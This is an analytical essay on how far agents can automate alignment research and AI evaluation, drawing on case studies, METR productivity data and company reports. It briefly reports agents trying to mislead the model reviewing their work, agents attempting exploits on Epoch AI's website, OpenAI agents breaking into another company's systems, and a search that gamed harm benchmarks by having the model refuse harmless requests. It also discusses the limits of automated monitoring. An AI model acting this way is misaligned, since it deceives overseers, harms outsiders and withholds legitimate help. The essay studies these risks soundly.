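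Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 of model use, GPU time, internet access and several AI reviewing tools. It reviewed the literature, debugged rented GPUs, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote a complete paper. The researchers stepped in only to fix a fault in the scaffold, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Nine of 11 collaborators had predicted that an agent would get stuck on errors it couldn't resolve, so the engineering went better than most of them expected.

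The original authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personality paper got a 2 and the alarm paper a 1.

In the personality study, the agent chose five traits by hand, such as cheerfulness and verbosity, without a principled reason. It measured each trait mainly by counting words from an associated list. But it had trained the model on text typical of the trait, so the count could rise only because the model had picked up some vocabulary. David Africa, the alignment researcher whose forecasts appear earlier, co-wrote the original paper and called this measure potentially circular. The agent had, in effect, built an evaluation of doubtful validity and based its research on it.

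In the alarm study, the agent tested a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked well and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". He also found little new in the agent's paper, and both reviewers said the writing made it hard to tell what mattered.

The agents had enough time and money to do better. In the personality study, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. In the alarm study, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never looked for another. Both agents spent less than half of their model budget.

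The agents also received useful criticism. Their reviewer, a separate copy of the agent that saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the same objections as the human experts, including that a fixed word list might measure the topic rather than verbosity. The agents needed to redesign the study, but instead they added caveats and narrowed their claims. So they could often recognise a weak measure but didn't replace it with a better one. However, Kirgis and colleagues can't say how good the AI reviewers are, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate.

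The researchers repeated the alarm study with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. This agent used real data in which conditions had changed, while Claude had relied mostly on artificial changes. But the Codex agent spent its whole model budget in just over two days, ran experiments that were too small, and made no new contribution.

### What two case studies can show

Two cases are very weak evidence of how often agents succeed. If agents could produce an acceptable paper for a share p of such questions, they would fail on both of two independent questions with probability (1 − p)². If the true success rate were 30%, the collaborators' median forecast, two failures would happen 49% of the time. Even a success rate of 78% would produce two failures about 5% of the time.

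The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some core team members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which could have affected the design or the interpretation. They have published the reviews and most of the underlying material so others can check them, and they plan to test newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5.

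How the agents failed is more informative than the number of failures, because one clear case is enough to show that an agent can do all of a study's engineering and still get the research badly wrong. The reviewers objected mainly to unsuitable measures, poorly chosen data and conclusions that didn't follow, and these problems are hard to attribute to the reviewers' taste or a shortage of computation.

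### Why the results differ

In the study by Chen and colleagues, people had already decided what counts as sycophancy, found tests for it and combined the results into a single number. An agent then had to raise that number. The agents in the case studies had to decide what would count as an answer, including which traits to study, how to measure them and when a negative result was convincing. In Carlsmith's terms, the first kind of work is close to "number-go-up" research, while the second requires the judgement of normal science. Agents also did worse on machine learning benchmarks that left more for them to decide.

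The feedback also differed. A team of agents working on one alignment failure typically saw more than 150 scores, and adding a caveat to a method's description didn't raise them. The agents in the case studies instead got written criticism, which they could answer by rewording a claim.

But the studies differ in other ways that could explain part of the contrast. Reducing a failure in a small model is easier than writing a paper good enough for a leading conference. If experts had reviewed the agents' training methods as papers, they might have rejected many of them too. On sycophancy, for example, 98% of the methods followed the same published approach. Chen and colleagues also had five agents work together on each failure, in a purpose-built scaffold.

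A cleaner test would give agents the same question, such as the alarm question, with and without a score. Researchers could supply datasets where they knew whether the change in conditions had reduced the model's accuracy, then score each alarm on how well it separated harmful changes from harmless ones. If agents did much better with the score, its absence would explain most of the gap. If they still did badly with the score, the problem would be more general.

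### Evaluations have to come first

The automated alignment research that worked best depended on evaluations that people had already prepared. Before accepting a benchmark, Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 of its examples and 25 model responses by hand. They checked that the labels were correct, that the benchmark differed from the other benchmarks for the same failure, and that it produced the intended behaviour instead of confusing the model. Each failure needed at least three benchmarks for the search and one for the final test. If all of these benchmarks got the full check, people inspected at least 2,000 items, not counting those from benchmarks they rejected. Other researchers had built most of the benchmarks.

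Evaluation work and alignment research are therefore two steps in a sequence as well as two jobs that agents might learn in parallel. For a given failure, let A be the date when agents can search well for a fix if they have a score, and let V be the date when a valid evaluation of that failure exists. The automated search can start at

max(A, V).

For sycophancy and jailbreaks, both dates have passed. For a failure that nobody knows how to test, V is still in the future, and better search agents won't make the start any earlier unless they also help with the evaluation. If evaluation design is automated a year later than machine learning engineering, fully automated work on newly discovered failures will also lag by at least a year, even if agents are already excellent at finding fixes.

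When search takes little effort, a poor evaluation also does more harm, because agents can try hundreds of ways to satisfy it. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues gave agents a single benchmark for prompt injection. The best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but only 2.0% on a related one, and it made the model worse on another (−11.9%). It did generalise to a fourth benchmark, where it closed 69.4%. In a larger experiment on jailbreaks, gains on a single benchmark didn't carry over to others on average. The researchers couldn't easily have predicted which benchmark would lead to general improvement, so they recommend using as many as possible.

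A trial on a 32-billion-parameter model shows how much one human decision can matter. Agents spent a week trying to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once, as measured by Petri. The highest-scoring version closed 48.0% of the gap by a combined measure, but it was rejected by a check for excessive refusals because it refused harmless requests more often than the untrained model did. The best version that passed every check closed only 21.6%. Chen and colleagues had added the refusal check in advance because they knew that refusing more requests is the easiest way for a model to look safe. Without it, the search would have selected a less helpful model with more than twice the measured safety improvement.

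Higher benchmark scores may also stop being useful after a point. When Chen and colleagues audited four deception methods from different parts of the leaderboard, the top-ranked method did no better than a mid-ranked one. With so few methods, they couldn't tell whether the benchmarks had reached their limit, the small model had reached its limit, or the gains were continuing too slowly to detect.

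Researchers also have to keep building good new evaluations. Chen and colleagues excluded any benchmark on which the untrained model already scored 0.9 or more, because it left too little room for improvement, and more benchmarks will fail this test as models get better. Some future failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each attempted fix will take much longer to score. This could slow alignment research more than capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get.

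### Whether agents could build those evaluations

Someone who expects both kinds of work to be automated together can reply that agents will soon build the evaluations too. Tools such as Petri and Anthropic's evaluation agent already do part of this, though in the trial on the 32-billion-parameter model people still defined the ten kinds of harm and the checks. If agents could do the rest, the steps would still happen in sequence, but agents could complete them all at machine speed, which would greatly strengthen the claim of a single schedule.

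The most important missing piece, which Chen and colleagues list as future work, is a system that turns a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic evaluation that reliably brings out the behaviour and is hard for the tested model to recognise as a test.

Researchers could test such a system on a new failure with no published benchmark, since an agent might otherwise imitate tests it had seen in training. One group of agents would build an evaluation from a few transcripts, and another would search for a fix using only that evaluation. Experts would separately build an evaluation of the same failure. Half of it would guide a second search for a fix, and the other half would stay hidden as the final test. If the fix from the agents' evaluation reduced the failure on the hidden test about as much as the fix from the experts' evaluation did, agents would have replaced people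 at this step.

One success wouldn't be enough, because some failures are much easier to test than others. The agents would also have to come up with safeguards, such as the check for excessive refusals, without a person suggesting them. The hidden test shouldn't rely only on judges from the same model family as the agents, because those judges might get the failure wrong in the same way.

Even then, a person would have supplied the first transcripts. For the whole process to run without people, agents would have to notice a new kind of failure among many ordinary conversations and recognise that it matters. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict new failures from those in earlier generations of models, but they haven't built it yet.

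## How much human work remains when agents write the code

Even if agents write all of an evaluation's code, evaluators may still have plenty to do. The most direct evidence of how much work would remain comes from METR, where Amy Deng analysed 5,305 transcripts of seven of its technical staff working with Claude Code in January 2026. Deng estimated that, on the tasks they used it for, they worked about 1.5 to 13 times as fast as they would have without AI.

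### How METR estimated the time saved

For each person and each day, Deng divided the time the tasks would have taken without AI by the time the person spent on them with AI. To measure the time with AI, Deng counted the ten-minute windows in which the person typed at least one message to an agent, counting each window once even if the person was directing several agents. This measure is rough because it counts a full ten minutes for a single short message and omits any window the person spent only reading an agent's code.

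Nobody knows how long the same tasks would have taken without AI, so Deng used an LLM judge to estimate it. One model shortened the transcripts, and GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to produce the successful output. Deng told GPT-5 to count failed work, abandoned work and time spent setting up agents as zero.

To check the judge, Deng compared its estimates with 34 human ones. Four staff members estimated times for 26 of their own transcripts, and one estimated times for eight more from the finished code changes and the task descriptions. On average, the judge's estimates were within a factor of two to three of the human ones. The correlation between the logarithms of the two sets of estimates was 0.83. But a judge that doubled every estimate would have the same correlation, and this judge did give longer times than people in most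 of the 34 cases. The results can therefore distinguish a tenfold saving from no saving, but they cannot reliably distinguish a fourfold saving from a sixfold one.

Deng regards the figures as a soft upper bound on uplift, meaning how much more a person gets done with AI than without it. One reason is that the judge probably overestimated how long tasks would take, partly because staff specialise and do their own work faster than a typical experienced engineer would. When Deng asked several staff how much time they had saved on particular days, all their answers were below the calculated figures.

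People also use agents for work they would otherwise skip. The staff member wouldn't have made three and a half of the eight sampled code changes without AI, and these accounted for about 47% of the estimated unaided time. In the most extreme transcript, the user typed two messages asking an agent to assess 23 software tools against a specification. The judge estimated that this would have taken a person 785 minutes, or 196 times as long as it took the user. Without an agent, the user might have looked at three of the tools, or none.

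The transcripts also leave out the work people did without Claude Code, and that work usually lowers the uplift for the whole job. The uplift measured from the transcripts is only a soft upper bound, because a person could gain even more from other AI tools, though Deng thought this unlikely for these seven people.

### Two ways to calculate the gain for a whole job

METR illustrates the effect of unassisted work with the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with Claude Code and four hours in meetings. If Claude Code makes her four times as fast at coding, that coding would have taken 16 hours without AI. Her eight hours of work would therefore have taken 16 + 4 = 20 hours, so her overall speedup is 2.5x.

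Now suppose that coding took up half of her *original* workload. Without AI, she would spend four hours coding and four in meetings. With AI, the coding takes one hour, so she finishes in five hours instead of eight. Her gain is

1 / (0.5/4 + 0.5) = 1.6x.

The two answers differ because "half" refers to the day with AI in one and the day without AI in the other. In METR's example, coding takes half of the day with AI, so it would have taken 16 of the 20 hours, or 80%, without AI. Putting 80% into the second formula also gives 2.5x.

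The first calculation estimates how long today's output would have taken without AI. It's the right one for interpreting transcripts, but it treats every extra hour of coding as worth doing. The second estimates how much sooner she can finish the work she already had, which is more useful to an organisation that has a fixed set of evaluations to run and wants to know how many people it needs.

The second formula also limits the gain. If coding is half of the original work, the gain is 1.6x when agents make coding four times as fast and about 1.9x when they make it 13 times as fast. It can't exceed 2x, even if coding takes no time. If coding is 90% of the work, making it four times as fast gives about 3.1x, and the limit is 10x. So for an evaluation team, the share of work that is coding, which job postings don't state, can matter more than how fast the agents are.

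METR's data gives a rough idea of how much human work remains. The table combines each person's time savings with the average hours they spent using Claude Code on days when they used it. The last column applies that calculation to an eight-hour day, assuming no time savings on the rest of the work.

| Staff member | Time savings on assisted tasks | Hours per day with Claude Code | Rough gain over the whole day |
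|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11.6x | 11.3 | 11.6x |
| B | 6.3x | 4.1 | 3.7x |
| C | 5.1x | 3.9 | 3.0x |
| D | 3.9x | 2.0 | 1.7x |
| E | 3.3x | 3.0 | 1.9x |
| F | 3.2x | 3.2 | 1.9x |
| G | 2.1x | 1.3 | 1.2x |

The median gain over the whole day is about 1.9x, before correcting for the judge's overestimates and the low-value extra tasks. Five of the seven people spent less than half of an eight-hour day with Claude Code. The seven are technical staff in general, not only people who build evaluations, and the data covers one month in early 2026.

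Staff member A, whose hours with Claude Code exceeded the assumed eight-hour day, worked very differently. He wrote detailed plans and instructions for checking the results, then let agents run for one to three hours or more while he started other sessions. He often had more than ten sessions open at once. If other evaluators come to work this way, they'll spend much less time on code, and most of their remaining work will be planning and checking.

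### Trials with open-source developers

A randomised trial can avoid estimating how long work would have taken without AI, because some of the work is done without it. METR's first trial used tools from early 2025 and found that experienced open-source developers took 19% *longer* with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Those tools are now long out of date.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones (METR, 2026). The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time (from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). An 18% reduction in time is a speedup of about 1.2 times, far below most of the figures from the transcripts.

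METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them by hand. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20 hours. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this problem worse. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI, so METR thinks the trial probably underestimated the speedup.

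*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found some support for this in the same data. The speedup was 6% overall but 12% on tasks that developers had predicted would be substantially quicker with AI. If developers tended to keep such tasks out of the trial, the 6% average would be too low. But 12% is still a small gain, so the trial's results fit with the transcripts only if the missing tasks include some with very large gains.

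The trial also made developers work on one task at a time, while the METR staff who saved the most time ran several agents at once. The two methods probably err in opposite directions, so the real gain for a typical METR engineer in early 2026 was probably between their estimates.

### What technical workers report

Surveys are easier to run than trials, but people aren't very good at judging how much AI helps them. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and managers. It asked how much faster they worked with AI and, separately, how much more *value* they produced. For example, one question asked how many copies of the respondent without AI access the team would need to replace them.

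The median answer for speed was 3x, while the medians for the three questions about value were between 1.4x and 2x. METR gives an example of how speed and value can differ. Suppose a researcher spends 10% of her week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Her speedup is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9x, but if the website hardly matters to her project, the value of her work has increased little.

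Even the answers about value may be too high. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average. METR also examined seven respondents who reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect public work from only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may not be typical.

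METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR's best guess is that the staff knew about the earlier overestimates and corrected for them, but it also suggests that their work may differ or offer fewer chances to switch to tasks where AI helps most. The survey results aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but if the difference lies in the work, evaluators may get less from AI than other technical workers do.

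### What the AI companies measure

The companies with the strongest models have also published measures of how much of their research AI does. Anthropic's is a prototype index based on internal records such as Slack messages, which rates different kinds of AI research and development on a scale created by Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the main levels:

| Level | What it means |
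|---|---|
| AL0 | AI isn't involved |
| AL3 ("collaborates") | AI does large parts of a task under close human direction |
| AL4 ("leads") | AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises |
| AL5 | AI works fully autonomously |

Claude "led" 26% of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% was at the level of collaboration or above. None of it was fully autonomous, so the 26% is a share of the work, not of the human hours saved. Someone who closely supervises Claude on a hard task might save much less time than someone who collaborates with it on an easy one.

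The index is self-reported, and Anthropic acknowledges that no standard method exists for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The increase was so large that its direction is probably more trustworthy than the exact percentage.

In its September 2026 post, OpenAI reported that people had intervened at least once in over half of its agents' *successful* four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. The task lengths are estimates of how long a person would take. An automated classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Leaving them out could make the figures less representative of evaluation work, where it's often hard to tell whether a task has succeeded.

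This figure doesn't show how much human time the agents needed, because one short correction and an hour of joint debugging both count as intervention. In OpenAI's November figures, agents succeeded on their own at only 35% of tasks that involved launching training runs. An evaluation engineer does similar work when launching a batch of trials. Even when an agent fails or leaves a task half finished, a person may save time by starting from its work.

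*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If six people with agents are worth as much as ten without them, each person's uplift is 10/6, or about 1.7x. The estimate comes from a hypothetical question about people's own tools, but it falls within the range from METR's survey.

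Anthropic's staff reported a much larger productivity gain, fourfold, from Claude Mythos Preview, but Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts that the real gain was that large. One reason is its estimate that making research labour about five times faster would be enough to double the overall pace of AI progress. If that estimate is right, a true fourfold gain should already have had an obvious effect. Anthropic, by contrast, had estimated that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed.

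An outside test also suggests that agents don't yet replace staff. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 report in which Epoch AI tried six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Epoch AI runs and analyses benchmarks, so these tasks are closer to evaluation work than those in most tests. But models that fall short of that standard could still save employees a lot of time.

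### Checking

When agents write more code, people have more code to check. Human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers called some of their agents' output "AI slop" that needs close review before anyone uses it at scale.

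Extra checking can use up a good part of the time saved. Suppose an evaluation takes 100 hours without AI: 60 for coding, 10 for checking and 30 for choosing the threat, interpreting the results and reporting them. Agents then replace the 60 hours of coding with 5 hours of giving instructions. If checking still takes 10 hours, the total falls to 45 hours, a 2.2x speedup. If checking rises to 25 hours because nobody on the team wrote the code, the total is 60 hours, a 1.7x speedup.

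Evaluators may also need to watch the tests while they run. Epoch AI reported that agents attempted exploits on its website in October 2026, during another organisation's alignment evaluation. Someone needs to be responsible for stopping a test that can harm outsiders.

### Demand for more and longer tests

Automation reduces the number of evaluators only if the amount of work grows more slowly than their productivity. If agents make a team 1.6 times as productive but the team has to run twice as many evaluations, it will need 2/1.6 = 1.25 times as many human hours as before.

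Demand seems to be growing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that evaluations meant to challenge models for years now saturate within months. Replacement tests have to be harder, which often means longer. Understanding AI describes a METR task in which people took about eight hours to speed up a financial testing tool with custom GPU code. If three people each attempt 20 such tasks, they work 480 hours in total. For 40-hour tasks, the total is 2,400 hours, more than a full-time employee works in a year. If models' time horizons double every four months and tests have to keep up, the human hours per task will grow eightfold each year.

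It may also become harder to recruit people to provide a baseline of unaided human work. The developers in METR's second trial didn't want to work without AI for $50 an hour.

LLM judges like Deng's could replace some of this timing. If a judge's estimates were off by the same factor of three on every task, the measured time horizon would shift by about 1.6 doublings, or six months of progress at that rate. Evaluators might accept that error when estimating a rough trend, but probably not when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold.

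OpenAI's experience suggests that heavy use of agents can coincide with more human safety work. The time its staff recorded on safety and alignment rose 77% from January to September 2026, as OpenAI hired people and moved existing researchers to this work. The increase sped up after the Hugging Face incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, so it partly reflects an unusual event. The recorded time also covers much more than evaluation.

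In one week of July 2026, safety received about 6% of the computation Anthropic used for AI research and development, but about 12% of the computation it used for AI-driven research and development, so safety researchers there don't seem to be lagging in using agents. Share of computation is a poor measure of human effort, though, and large training experiments in other areas may explain why safety's overall share was lower.

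### Independence from the model under test

A model that writes its own test, grades its own answers and drafts its own safety report could miss the same weakness at every step, or deliberately hide it. Concealment is plausible because agents in alignment experiments have already tried to mislead the model reviewing their work.

This is an argument for a separate checker, though not necessarily a human one. Evaluators could use another developer's model, or an older one they have studied more. But models trained on similar data may make similar mistakes, and someone has to decide which checker to trust. If people hand that decision to a third model, they have to decide whether to trust that model too.

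Evaluators also need to be independent of the developer, which has a financial interest in the result. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access to its systems and data comparable to an employee's. This would create work for people that better agents wouldn't directly remove, because governments and the public may want to hold a person or institution responsible. But an institution can be independent with very few staff if its own agents do most of the work.

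### Whether agents can do the checking too

The main objection is that agents are getting better at checking, too. In PaperBench, human experts needed dozens of hours to grade one attempt at replicating a paper. The Decoder's *LLMs struggle to match human researchers in paper replication test* reports that, in April 2025, an LLM judge matched human grading with 83% accuracy and cost $66 per paper instead of thousands of dollars.

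Anthropic has gone much further in monitoring its own agents. An automated system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for additional automated review, and people see about 50 of the most serious cases. Since the system flags one or two transcripts in every thousand, people look at no more than about one in a million. Anthropic has little choice at that scale, but the figures don't show how many serious cases the system misses.

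To find that out, people have to check a sample themselves, which may take little work. If a judge agrees with people about 83% of the time, a random sample of around 220 cases is enough to estimate its accuracy to within five percentage points. At five minutes per case, checking the sample would take about 18 hours. The required sample is about the same whether the judge grades a thousand cases or a million, so the human work per case graded shrinks as the number of cases grows.

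Rare but serious errors take much longer to rule out. To be 95% confident that a judge misses a dangerous behaviour in fewer than one in 1,000 transcripts, a person would have to check about 3,000 random transcripts and find no misses. This would take 250 hours at the same pace, and the evaluator might have to repeat it whenever the judge, the tested model or the type of task changed. Agents could reduce the work by picking out the most suspicious transcripts, but people would still have to sample the others to find what the agents had overlooked.
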